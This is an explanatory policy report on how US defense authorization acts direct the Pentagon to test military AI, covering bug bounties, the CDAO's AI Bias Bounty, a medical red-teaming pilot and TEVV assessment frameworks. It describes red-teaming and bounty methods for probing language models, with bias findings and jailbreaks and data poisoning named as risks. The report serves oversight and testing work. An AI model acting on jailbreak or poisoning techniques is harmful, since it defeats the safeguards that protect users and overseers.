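# Defense authorization law on testing and assuring military AI: the Senate Armed Services Committee's provisions

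## How Congress directs the Pentagon to test AI

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual United States law that sets policy for the Department of Defense and authorizes most of its spending. The Senate Armed Services Committee (SASC) and its House counterpart write the first drafts. Congress has passed the act every year for more than six decades, and CSET, a technology policy research center at Georgetown University, counts it among the few "must-pass" bills each year. Members who want the military to do something, on almost any subject, therefore try to add it to this bill.

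The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024, which became law on 22 December 2023, has a subtitle on AI. Parts of that subtitle direct the Defense Department to look for flaws in its AI models and to check its AI systems against a test framework. Independent operational testing is governed mostly by older law.

### Testing terms and the two main offices

A drone might carry an image classifier, software that marks the military trucks in video frames. Test and evaluation (T&E) means measuring how well the classifier performs and then judging whether that is good enough for its use. The contractor or the program office usually does the early rounds, called developmental testing, while the design can still change, to find faults and check the software against its specification. In operational testing, a typical military crew flies the drone under realistic conditions, such as haze, jamming,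 or enemy trucks parked under nets, so testers can learn whether the crew can do its mission with it.

A hypothetical example shows why a good result in developmental testing may not carry over to the field. Suppose the classifier correctly marks 95 of every 100 military trucks and wrongly marks 2 of every 100 civilian ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, about 98 percent of its marks are right. If the drone then flies over a district with 10 military trucks and 1,000 civilian ones, the same software with the same error rates gives the crew nine or ten correct marks and about 20 false ones, so roughly two in three are wrong.

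The longer term TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification means checking that the builders built the classifier as specified, for example that it processes each frame fast enough on the drone's own processor. Validation means checking whether it suits its purpose. A classifier can meet its specification and still be no use to a crew that needs to tell a missile launcher from a fuel truck. Assurance is the justified confidence, based on this evidence, that the system will behave as intended in its intended use. If the contractor retrains the classifier on new images, some of the old evidence no longer applies, and that confidence may no longer be justified.

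In the 2024 act, Congress gave the main AI testing duties to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO). Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the CDAO's office in 2021 to help make the department "a digital and AI-enabled enterprise".

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), independently oversees the department's operational testing. The 2024 act's AI subtitle does not mention this official.

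### How a provision gets into the act

A provision usually starts in a committee markup, a meeting where members propose changes to a draft and vote on them. SASC does most of its markup in closed session. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the committee's seven subcommittees met on 8 and 9 June 2026, and only the Subcommittee on Personnel met in public. The full committee met in closed session on 9 and 10 June and filed its bill and report on 15 June. The House committee had published its draft text on 26 May, nine days before its markup.

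The final wording of an AI testing requirement that began in SASC is public, but because the committee worked on it behind closed doors, there is little record of who asked for it, what the Defense Department objected to, or whether a stronger version was rejected.

After markup, the bill goes to the Senate floor, where any senator can propose amendments. Leaders often bundle the uncontroversial ones into one package. The House passes its own version. Negotiators from both chambers, led by the armed services committees, then settle the differences, either in a formal conference committee or informally. They can drop a provision, soften it, or merge it with a similar one from the other chamber. Both chambers then vote on the compromise, and the president signs or vetoes it.

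### Which words bind

In the enacted text, "shall" creates a duty and "may" gives permission. Section 1543 of the 2024 act has both. Within 270 days of enactment, the Secretary of Defense "shall establish" a prize competition for technology that detects or watermarks AI-generated content. Participants "may include" companies, universities and federal agencies, so the Secretary can decide which of them to include. The difference matters more in section 1542, under which the CDAO "shall develop" a bug bounty program (one that pays outsiders to find flaws) but "may carry out" that program.

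Even when a provision says the department "shall" do something, nothing enforces it automatically. The AI subtitle sets deadlines and requires briefings to Congress, but it has no penalty for missing them. If the department is late, the committees can hold hearings, restrict money in a later bill, or write a tighter provision the next year.

Committee report language is weaker still. With each bill, the committee publishes a report that explains the provisions and often directs officials to brief Congress or study a question. The report is not part of the bill Congress votes on, so an official who ignores an AI testing demand that appears only in the report does not violate a statute. Officials still have good reason to comply, because the same committee will write next year's bill.

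An authorization act such as the NDAA permits a program and recommends a level of funding, but the department can spend only what Congress provides in a separate appropriations act, which different committees write. The common shorthand "defense spending bill", which *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) uses for the NDAA, is therefore slightly misleading. The operative words also differ. The Senate Appropriations Committee's November 2026 draft, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), uses the wording "the following sums are appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury". The two kinds of bill still rely on each other. The committee's summary of that draft, *Defense, 2027*, describes a 3.6 percent military pay raise as fully funded and "consistent with" SASC's bill.

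Authorized and appropriated amounts can also differ widely, as they did for the CDAO in 2023. *FY24 NDAA AI Tracker* (Kaushik, Alexander and Titus, 2023), compiled for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, lists the figures. The administration requested $615.2 million for the office's largest development line. The House authorization bill included $570.2 million, and the Senate's included the full request. Senate appropriators then put $246.0 million on that line, while the House passed an appropriations bill with $704.5 million. Most of the Senate reduction moved work to other budget lines, including a new initiative called Alpha-1, so it was not a cut of that size to military AI.

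This is why the phrase "subject to the availability of appropriations" matters in an NDAA. Congress attached it to the bug bounty duty in section 1542 but not to the testing process in section 1544.

### Where the 2024 AI provisions came from

The AI subtitle of the 2024 act covers sections 1541 to 1545, and less than half of it came from SASC's own bill. Kaushik and colleagues recorded two relevant provisions in the bill that came out of committee in July 2023: the watermarking competition (section 218) and a broad order to review the department's AI strategy and issue new guidance (section 222).

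The bug bounty came later, on the Senate floor. Four senators, Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, were hosting a series of senators-only briefings on AI that summer. They put together a package of amendments under the name "AI, Group of Four", and the Senate included it when it passed its NDAA on 27 July 2023. DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers pass AI ‘Group of Four’ amendments package in Senate NDAA* lists the contents:

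- a bug bounty program for "foundational" AI models, meaning generative models that train on broad data and can serve many tasks;
- a study of vulnerabilities in military applications of AI;
- a report on data sharing within the Defense Department;
- reports from financial regulators on gaps in their knowledge of AI.

Only the bug bounty and the vulnerability study ended up in the AI subtitle.

The House supplied the part closest to a standing test requirement. Section 220 of its bill directed the CDAO to develop a process for assessing whether the department's AI was working responsibly, and for fixing what was not. The House also proposed changes to the CDAO's authority to buy technology. If one lines up the two chambers' bills with the final text by subject, the ancestry looks like this:

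| Section of the 2024 act | Subject | Where it began |
|---|---|---|
| 1541 | The CDAO's authority to buy technology | House bill, section 826 |
| 1542 | Bug bounty for foundational AI models | Senate floor package, section 6097 |
| 1543 | Competition on detecting and watermarking AI content | SASC's bill, section 218 |
| 1544(a) | AI strategies, plans and guidance | SASC's bill, section 222 |
| 1544(b) | Process for checking AI against a TEVV framework | House bill, section 220 |
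| 1545 | Study of vulnerabilities in military AI | Senate floor package, section 6098 |

Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Advance Artificial Intelligence Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* (2023), a law firm's summary of the compromise that negotiators released in December 2023, lists the bug bounty in both chambers' bills. This is probably wrong, since CSET's side-by-side comparison marks the bounty as absent from the House bill, and Kaushik and colleagues' list of House provisions omits it too.

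The negotiators also revised the provisions they combined. The House had wanted to raise the CDAO's yearly buying limit from $75 million to $125 million and to extend the authority from 2025 to 2029. AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023), a copy of the subtitle in a database of AI laws, includes the extension but not the higher limit. It also adds a requirement that the department send Congress a plan for using the authority within 30 days and, within 90 days, demonstrate a working capability that it had bought this way.

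The floor amendment would have required the CDAO to complete the vulnerability study with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Energy Department and other federal bodies. The enacted version makes the Secretary of Defense responsible for the study, drops the list of partners, and names an interim briefing as the CDAO's task.

SASC deserves only part of the credit for the 2024 testing mandates. The bug bounty and the vulnerability study came from four senators at the floor stage, and the process for checking AI against a test framework came from the House. The committee's leaders did have a say over all of the final wording, because they helped negotiate it.

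### The fiscal 2027 bills

The bills for fiscal year 2027 have met much more resistance, for reasons that have almost nothing to do with AI. SASC approved its version by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June 2026 and sent it to the Senate as S. 4784. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 on a cloture motion to limit debate on whether to take up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed. Lee reported that Democrats had blocked the bill over President Trump's war in Iran. Republican leaders kept trying, and the action history in LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists further motions to take up the bill on 20, 23 and 27 July, the last entry.

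The House committee approved the House bill, H.R. 8800, by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June. On 30 June, the full House rejected the rule that would have set the terms of debate, 198 to 224. A second rule passed by three votes on 21 July. It also attached the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification requirements nationwide and had already stalled in the Senate. The House passed H.R. 8800 on 22 July, 216 to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the Iran war.

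The Senate has not taken up its own bill, S. 4784. In September, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight noted that the Senate might enter negotiations with only the committee's text (POGO, 2026). The Group of Four's bug bounty got into the 2024 act through a floor amendment. If the Senate never debates S. 4784, senators cannot add new AI testing provisions that way for 2027 and will have to persuade the negotiators directly. The House had its floor stage, with 320 amendments eligible for debate.

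By early December the NDAA had become part of a larger year-end deal. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that on 3 December Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step on a shell bill, a placeholder whose text the Senate can replace. The plan was to combine the NDAA with a stopgap measure to fund the government, whose existing funding was due to run out on 11 December. Thune said the defense bill had "come together" enough to pass if there was a bill to carry it. Senate Republicans were also becoming more open to a Democratic proposal that could block money for offensive operations against Iran, but it was unclear whether Trump and House Republicans would accept it.

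Negotiators had not released a compromise text at that point. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists the markup and floor documents for H.R. 8800 and nothing later. A December finish would not be unusual. Since fiscal 1977, the act has become law an average of 45 days after the fiscal year starts on 1 October, and the 2024 act took 82 days. The deadline is 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends and any bill it has not passed lapses.

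## Bug bounties and red-teaming for AI models

The Defense Department could use a bug bounty to test whether someone can trick a supply chatbot into revealing another unit's records. Outsiders who meet the entry rules would try to do so, and the department would pay for each flaw that its reviewers accept. If nobody reports anything, the chatbot may be sound, or the prizes may have been too small to attract good searchers.

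The department could instead assign a red team, a group that acts as an adversary with a specific goal, such as stealing a particular file. A red team often gets more access than the public would, perhaps to the records system behind the chatbot. If the team fails, the department learns only that this group did not succeed with the time and access it had.

In a formal test, testers choose prompts in advance to represent expected use, then count failures. If 300 representative prompts produce no failure, the testers can be about 95 percent confident that the true failure rate on such prompts is below 1 percent. A bounty or a red team cannot provide such an estimate, because participants look where they expect failures. But a determined attacker might need only an afternoon to find a rare trick that a formal test would miss.

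In practice, the terms "bug bounty" and "red-teaming" overlap. The Pentagon has used "red-teaming" for exercises with its own staff and for one that paid cash. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces the term to military and cybersecurity work. *AI Red Teaming*, from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines AI red-teaming as evaluation by a third party and treats it as a subset of testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV).

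### Section 1542 clause by clause

Section 1542 of the 2024 act gave the CDAO 180 days, until 19 June 2024, to develop a bug bounty program for foundational AI models "being integrated into the missions and operations" of the department. The CDAO may work with other federal agencies on the design.

Because the CDAO only "may carry out" the program, it could write the entry rules, payment scale and review process, never run the program, and still comply. The condition that appropriations be available is therefore a little odd, since it applies to the inexpensive planning when the costly step of running the program is already voluntary.

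The Secretary of Defense must also ensure, "as may be appropriate", that contracts allow for participation in the program. This could matter a good deal because a company's terms of use may forbid outsiders from attacking its model. But the Secretary decides when such a contract term is appropriate.

Under a final rule of construction, the department need not use any foundational model, and it may adopt one without running the bounty first. The section does not require anyone to fix the problems that participants find. The only follow-up is a briefing to the defense committees, due by 22 December 2024, on the bounty programs that the CDAO "considers relevant" and on long-term plans for them.

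The bug bounty program was already optional when it reached negotiators. Senator Mike Rounds's stand-alone bill, S. 2502, the *Artificial Intelligence Bug Bounty Act of 2023*, used the words "may carry out". He introduced it on 26 July 2023, one day before the Senate passed its NDAA with the Group of Four package. The bill went to SASC and no further, according to the bill tracker CongressDocket (2023).

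| Subject | S. 2502 as introduced | Section 1542 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a program | Within 180 days | Within 180 days, if appropriations are available |
| Running the program | Optional | Optional |
| Contracts | Every contract must allow participation | Contracts must allow it "as may be appropriate" |
| Coverage | Foundational AI "products", with no definition | Foundational AI "models", with a definition |
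| Adopting a model without the bounty | Allowed | Allowed |

Congress softened the duty to develop a program and the duty on contracts. The contract change is easy to defend, since the original wording would have applied to contracts for boots and diesel. The change in coverage may have mattered more.

### Which models the bounty covers

The act defines a foundational AI model as "an adaptive generative model" trained on "a broad set of unlabeled data sets" and usable for different tasks with minimal fine-tuning. A label is an answer that someone attaches to a piece of training data, such as "truck" on a photograph. Fine-tuning is extra training on a smaller, more specialized data set.

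A general chatbot fits the definition. It learns mostly by predicting the next word in a huge body of unlabeled text, and it can then summarize a report or write code. Developers usually train it further on human ratings, which are a kind of label, but the definition does not require all the data to be unlabeled. The word "adaptive" is harder to apply. The more natural reading is that users can adapt the model to new tasks. If it meant that the model keeps learning while people use it, many chatbots would not qualify.

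The bounty does not cover a target classifier trained on labeled images of military trucks, because the classifier is not generative, does only one job, and learned from labeled data. Even if the contractor started with a vision model trained on unlabeled images, the finished classifier would still not be generative. Mistakes by this kind of system could contribute to a strike on the wrong vehicle.

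The hardest of these cases is a planning tool, such as a general language model that a contractor has fine-tuned on staff documents to draft courses of action. The underlying model meets the definition of a foundational model, but the finished tool arguably does not, because it does only one thing. An official could include the tool because a foundational model is being integrated into it, or could limit the bounty to the underlying model and miss any flaw introduced by the fine-tuning. The tool would have been easier to include under S. 2502, which left "products" undefined.

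A bill text from the Senate Commerce Committee omits the narrower terms "generative" and "unlabeled". It defines a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. That definition would still exclude the truck classifier, but it would include a large vision model that supports many uses without generating images.

The AI subtitle creates no red-teaming program. Red teams appear only in section 1544(a)(11), which requires a plan to defend the department against adversarial AI. Under that plan, the Secretary must identify organizations that can supply capabilities to the department's "cyber red teams". The provision concerns equipping existing teams and does not require them to attack any AI model the department is buying.

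The authority to run the subtitle's other contest, the section 1543 competition on detection and watermarking, expired on 31 December 2025.

### The AI Bias Bounty

The CDAO opened its first AI bounty on 29 January 2024, 38 days after the act became law, so it had probably planned the exercise beforehand. The office's Responsible AI Division led it, and the software firms ConductorAI and Bugcrowd ran it until 27 February. The department already had a program for paying outside hackers, "Hack the Pentagon", which dates from 2016 (Nextgov, *Pentagon's new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems*, 2024). The AI bounty offered $24,000 in total for examples of bias against legally protected groups in a large language model.

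The most detailed account of the contest is *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, by the winner, a security researcher who writes as securingdev. The first 35 people to produce five valid findings in a qualifying round earned places in the contest. Most of the prize money went to the top three. Participants typed "conceivable but notional" military uses into a chat window connected to an open-source model and clicked a button to report biased answers.

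The winner submitted 150 findings. When the prompt asked which companies' proposals should go forward and included details about the chief executives, the model regularly chose firms led by men with Anglo-Saxon names. For a medical research project, it favored young men even though the prompt asked for a diverse group. It also discriminated against pregnant women.

In one test the model picked the same three people out of five, ten times in a row. The winner put the odds of this happening by chance at under 0.06 percent, which is very cautious, because the odds would be about one in a billion if every trio were equally likely. But repetition alone is weak evidence of bias, since a chatbot with little randomness in its settings will repeat almost any choice. Changing one detail, such as a candidate's sex, while holding the rest fixed gives stronger evidence. The winner describes moving toward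 that method before the contest round.

The reports were difficult to review. According to securingdev, the organizers had no taxonomy of findings and no clear rule for what counted as bias, and they rejected some answers because the model had hedged with words like "may" or "likely". ConductorAI changed some of the rules between the two rounds.

The CDAO said that a second bias bounty would "soon follow". MeriTalk's *DoD Launches First AI Bias Bounty Exercise* names BiasBounty.AI as another partner for the two exercises. It is unclear whether the second took place. A January 2025 department release, reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, mentions a red-teaming exercise with "a financial bounty" in spring 2024. That exercise could be the second bounty, or it could be the first with an imprecise date.

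### The military medicine pilot

The same release announced the results of a larger exercise under the Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming (CAIRT) Assurance Program. Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, ran the exercise for the CDAO. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services tested three popular language models. The two possible uses they tested were summarizing clinical notes and answering medical questions as an advisory chatbot.

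According to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’*, participants volunteered and invented patients instead of using real records. The organizers hid the models' identities to prevent bias in the evaluation, and the department later declined to name the models. No published account mentions prize money for this pilot.

The participants reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, or roughly four per person, and some related to patients' demographics. The department gave few details beyond the total. Without the number of conversations or a breakdown by model, outsiders cannot calculate an error rate or tell which of the three models did best.

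The department said the exercise would also produce benchmark datasets, which are fixed sets of test cases that it could use on future vendors' models. The CDAO was also writing a playbook so that other parts of the department could run their own exercises. Matthew Johnson, who led the pilot for the CDAO, called the program "an essential pathfinder" (Defense One, 2025).

### Whether a search for bias was enough

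The CDAO has a reasonable legal case that it met section 1542. Congress did not define "bug bounty" or list the flaws it had in mind, and unfair treatment of pregnant women is a flaw in a model that might help choose officers. The section required the CDAO only to develop a program, and the briefing clause lets the CDAO decide which bounties are relevant.

The Bias Bounty was a much narrower search for flaws in military AI than the section's wording suggests. Participants attacked an open-source chatbot in made-up uses, whereas the section concerns models the department is preparing to use in its operations. The prizes also encouraged them to look only for bias. When securingdev asked about policy changes that might follow from new abortion laws, the model repeated the word "rules" over and over. The reviewers marked the report "Not Applicable" because they did not count a malfunction as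 bias.

Section 1512 of the fiscal 2026 act later required a security policy for the department's AI. According to Legis1, a legislative news service, the risks the section lists include data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). A bounty that pays only for finding bias doesn't reward people for finding either of these.

The medical pilot had a wider scope and more realistic tasks, but its participants came from the department itself and were apparently unpaid. Neither exercise combined cash rewards, outside participants, a broad range of flaws and a model the department was about to use.

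There is no public sign of another CAIRT exercise since January 2025, or of the finished playbook. Since then, the department's use of these models has grown greatly. Its generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), and eight companies agreed in May to put their AI on classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

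Although no bounty is visible, the department does test models in other ways. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the department approved a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work in August 2026 after months of security testing. Outsiders, however, do not seem to have a paid, public way to help.

### The argument over optional wording

In *CAIP Applauds Passage of NDAA* (2023), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, named the bug bounty as one of the measures it was most excited about. The usual argument for leaving such a program optional is flexibility. The CDAO cannot invite the public onto a classified network, and it may get more from a red team or a formal test for the same money. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) partly supports this view, since it treats red-teaming as only a small part of the tools that AI security needs. The messy reviewing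 in 2024 is another reason to try a bounty before making it permanent.

Critics of the department's approach mostly object to its reliance on one-off exercises, which the word "may" allows. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the department to go beyond "vendor-led or ad hoc evaluations" and to red-team models before deployment. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, argue that adversarial evaluation must be ongoing for developers and users to understand the range of risks. They have a stake in this, since one of them, Rumman Chowdhury, co-founded Humane Intelligence.

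The case for flexibility was stronger in December 2023 than it is now. The CDAO had not yet run an AI bounty, and Congress could not know what a good one would look like. By early 2025 the office had results from two exercises and a list of things to fix, but there is no public record of what followed. Congress could have kept most of the flexibility by requiring the CDAO either to run the program or to explain to the committees why it had not.

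Recent proposals would instead make reporting compulsory. A House subcommittee draft released in May 2026, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would require the Secretary to set up a central program for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It would cover AI in general, including the truck classifier. For the most serious problems, the department would have to confirm that its fixes were in place before it continued using the system.

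The draft would protect service members, employees and contractors who report in good faith, but it offers no bounty and no similar protection for outside researchers. In a law firm's analysis, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD*, Brown (2026) notes that the protection applies only to retaliation based on "that report alone". Brown also expects that some contractors may become more reluctant to share unfinished models.

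In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would require AI contractors with deals worth $100 million or more to report material vulnerabilities within seven days and national security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was moving toward deploying very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place". The seven days start only when a company discovers that a problem is material. A bounty would give outsiders a reason to look for problems before then.

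## Checking AI against a test framework

Section 1544(b) of the 2024 act requires the Secretary of Defense, acting through the CDAO, to create a process for checking the department's AI against a test framework. The process covers AI technology "used by the Department of Defense", which includes the truck classifier that the bug bounty leaves out.

### The steps in section 1544(b)

The CDAO first validates and selects a TEVV framework, a set of methods and standards for testing AI and judging the results. The framework must put "responsible artificial intelligence principles" into practice. The section does not define these, but in 2020 the department adopted five: its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A reliable system has well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety and effectiveness within them. People can switch off a governable system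 if it starts to behave in unintended ways.

The Secretary then writes "clear criteria" for deciding whether a system complies. According to the enacted text in AGORA, the criteria must account for the department's similar existing criteria and for weaknesses that hostile AI from China, Russia or other adversaries could exploit. If a system fails, the department must report the failure and try to fix it. If the fix does not work, the department must stop using the technology "until effective remediation is achievable".

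On paper, this is a much stronger duty than the bug bounty because every step is mandatory. But the section sets no deadline for repairs, and the department can keep using a failing system while it attempts them. It does not specify who must receive the report of a failure. Read literally, the word "achievable" would let the department resume using a system once a fix is possible, before anyone has made it. The section also does not require the department to assess every system, or to assess a system before it reaches the troops.

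The deadline for the whole process was 120 days after enactment, 20 April 2024, with a briefing to the defense committees by 20 May. The same 120 days applied to the 14 tasks in section 1544(a), which include:

- metrics for monitoring AI performance;
- a plan to protect models and their data from tampering;
- a plan to make commercial language models available on classified networks;
- clearer guidance on the human role when AI generates options for attack.

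The section does not require the department to publish the framework, the criteria or any result. But the department must explain the process to the people who build and use its AI, so some description of it should circulate internally.

### A classifier that fails in fog

As a made-up example, suppose testers show the truck classifier 1,000 images of military trucks, 900 in clear weather and 100 in fog. It finds 855 of the trucks in clear weather (95 percent) and 60 of those in fog (60 percent), for an overall rate of 91.5 percent.

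The classifier passes if the criterion is 90 percent overall, but fails if it is 90 percent in each kind of weather. Both are "clear criteria", and the statute allows either. The overall criterion is a poor guide for a unit that flies half its missions in fog, because the same classifier would find only 77.5 percent of the trucks for that unit.

Suppose the CDAO chooses the stricter rule. The department reports the failure, and the contractor retrains the classifier on foggy images. On a new test it finds 82 percent of the trucks in fog, which is better but still a failure. The department could stop using the classifier or tell crews to use it only in clear weather. The statute also leaves open whether that restriction counts as "effective remediation." I expect most program offices would say it does, with some justification if crews can tell when the fog is thick enough to matter.

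The number of test images also matters. If a later version finds 92 of 100 trucks in fog, it could easily have scored above 90 percent by chance. Testers would need the same 92 percent score on roughly 500 foggy images to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is above 90 percent. Those images cost money, and the statute does not specify how much evidence is enough.

Congress therefore set the order of the steps and the final consequence. It left the CDAO to choose the thresholds, the test conditions and the amount of evidence, and those choices largely determine which systems pass.

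### An office that promotes AI and picks its test

One objection is that the CDAO has a reason to prefer the 91.5 percent figure, because its job is to get AI into use. The same subtitle of the 2024 act that directed the office to select the test framework also extended its authority to buy technology.

There are still decent arguments for the arrangement. The CDAO has the technical staff, and a framework written by people who don't build AI could easily include tests that nobody can run. The office also works with developers early, when problems are easier to fix. These are good reasons to give the CDAO a large part in writing the standard, but not to have it validate the standard as well.

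The conflict has sharpened since 2024. On 13 November 2026 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, following a September executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) describes the office as responsible for getting tools to troops "at speed and scale". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, quotes a strategy memo from earlier in the year in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This does not prove that the office has lowered a test standard, but it makes the standard harder to take on trust while the criteria remain unpublished.

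Cameron Stanley oversees the renamed office, and Andy Mapes is the principal deputy. The new name does not change the statutes, so the office still has the duties Congress gave to the CDAO. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the leadership page of the office's website now lists only those two positions. It used to list more, and contractors and the public can no longer look up who is in charge of the office's testing. An anonymous source told Vincent that several senior roles are unfilled.

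### The vulnerability study

Section 1545 required the department to study, within a year, by 22 December 2024, how well its military AI applications work and where they are vulnerable. The CDAO had to give the committees an interim briefing by 19 June 2024. The study had to cover several problems that a test of one classifier on a fixed set of images would miss.

One is interpretability, the ability to work out why a model produced a particular answer. If the classifier finds trucks by recognizing the muddy tracks around them, it may do very well on a test set where most trucks have such tracks and then fail on a paved road. Testers who could see what the model relies on would know to test it on paved roads. The study had to assess the research needed before the military could use such methods.

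Systems can also cause problems when they interact. For example, the classifier might pass its tests, and so might a separate tool that sends more drones to places with many marked trucks. In fog, the classifier could produce a cluster of false marks, and the second tool would then send more drones, which would take more foggy pictures and lead to more false marks. Each tool would be doing what its own test rewarded, so only a test of the two together would reveal the loop. The section calls such effects "emergent behavior."

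The study also had to consider "increased agency", meaning AI that takes more steps on its own. That was a fairly forward-looking request in 2023. If a tool places a supply order instead of just recommending it, an officer may not have a chance to catch a mistake.

Finally, the Secretary had to list the metrics, test facilities, audit capabilities and staff that the department would need to keep assessing these risks, and identify unfunded research gaps. This inventory may have been the most useful part of the assignment, since the process in section 1544(b) depends on having staff and facilities to run the tests. But the process was due eight months before the inventory.

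### Evidence of delivery

Both products were due to congressional committees, so the public can't tell from the due dates whether the department delivered them. The final report on the vulnerability study had to be unclassified, apart from an optional classified annex, so the department could release most of it, but section 1545 does not require it to.

In November 2023, a month before the act became law, the CDAO released a Responsible AI Toolkit, which guides project teams through questions and tools for finding and managing risks. The office could have built the required framework around it, but the toolkit alone would not satisfy section 1544(b), which also calls for a pass-or-fail judgment, reports of failures, and a way to stop using a system across all of the department's components.

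In December 2025 Congress ordered a "standardized assessment framework" for AI models that the department was already using. It would have had less reason to do so if a department-wide framework had been working well since April 2024. This is weak evidence at best, because the department's use of language models had changed so much that even a good framework from early 2024 might have needed replacing. A House draft from May 2026 still cites section 1544 as a requirement that new AI policy must fit.

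### Tools and places for testing

A framework is of little use to a program office that cannot run the tests. The CDAO has addressed this mainly through the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a collection of shared software for testing AI models that initially focused on computer vision. One of its tools alters images to imitate changes in the sensor or the surroundings. A tester could use software like this to produce foggy versions of clear photographs at little cost, though it would be wise to check some of the results against real fog.

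Physical testing is largely the responsibility of the military services, which run the ranges, and the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the department's major ranges and test facilities. A company with a new drone may have trouble finding out which range could test it. Section 213 of the House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 subcommittee draft would require the center to build a digital directory within 180 days of enactment. The directory would list federal, state, university, nonprofit and commercial test sites, with their equipment and a contact for booking time. The center would decide which contractors and universities could see it.

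The same section would allow the center to set up regional test hubs inside or outside the United States. When choosing locations, the center's director would have to consider whether a region helps testers simulate realistic threats and environmental conditions. For the truck classifier, a hub could be on a foggy coast. The section would require the directory but not the hubs, and neither is specific to AI.

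Congress had already added some digital infrastructure in the fiscal 2026 act. The House Armed Services Committee's *Fostering Innovation & Technology*, a summary of that act, lists a digital test and evaluation environment and a pilot program for using commercial software in testing. Section 1534 of the act also created a task force on AI "sandboxes", computing environments where staff can try out models without affecting live systems. Basumallik and colleagues praise the provision's attention to training ordinary staff but note that it gives less detail on how successful experiments move into real use.

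### The assessment framework in the 2026 act

Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act, which became law on 18 December 2025, again addressed the problem of a common standard. This time the idea appeared in SASC's own bill. Maher (2025) reported in *Senate authorizers tell DOD to plan better to leverage AI* that the committee's version would have the department's AI chief set up a cross-functional team, made up of members from several offices.

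As enacted, the section has the CDAO lead the team. The other members include information and AI officers from the services and combatant commands, the services' acquisition executives, and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. DOT&E is not on the list, although the Secretary may add other offices.

The team must write a framework that covers performance standards, documentation, test procedures, security and ethical principles. The framework must also set levels of assessment according to the risk of each use, so a model could face lighter testing for drafting meeting notes than for use in a targeting cell, and it must include a way to reuse assessments from other federal agencies. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) gives the team two purposes, to evaluate models and to enable their "rapid development or procurement".

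| Subject | Section 1544(b), 2024 act | Section 1533, 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The CDAO | A team that the CDAO heads |
| Framework due | 20 April 2024 | 1 June 2027 |
| Which systems need an assessment | Not specified | All "major" AI systems |
| Assessments due | No separate date | 1 January 2028 |
| If a system fails | Report, repair, and stop use if repair fails | Not specified |
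| Briefing to Congress | By 20 May 2024 | Within 30 days after each milestone is complete |

Section 1533 has firmer coverage than the older section 1544(b) because it requires an assessment of every major system by a fixed date, but it sets no consequence for failing. Section 1544(b) is not repealed, so the CDAO could select the new framework for that section's process too. A system that failed the new tests would then have to be repaired or taken out of use. Congress did not require the CDAO to make that choice, and otherwise a major system could fail its assessment in 2028 without any consequence under section 1533.

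The definition of "major" leaves out some important systems. To qualify, a system must have at least 500 users in the department each year and be tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. The GenAI.mil platform easily meets the user threshold, but a targeting tool with 60 specialist users would not, no matter how dangerous its mistakes were. Basumallik and colleagues similarly argue that some of the most powerful systems might be available to only a small number of people. A cutoff keeps the workload manageable, but counting users is a crude way to estimate risk when the team must already sort models by the risk of their use.

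They also criticize the vague terms and the lack of performance thresholds, though they accept that thresholds in a statute could soon be out of date. Their complaint about timing is harder to answer, because the framework is due almost 18 months after enactment and AI companies release new models many times a year. The 120 days in the 2024 act were probably too few for a department-wide process, but Congress seems to have overcorrected.

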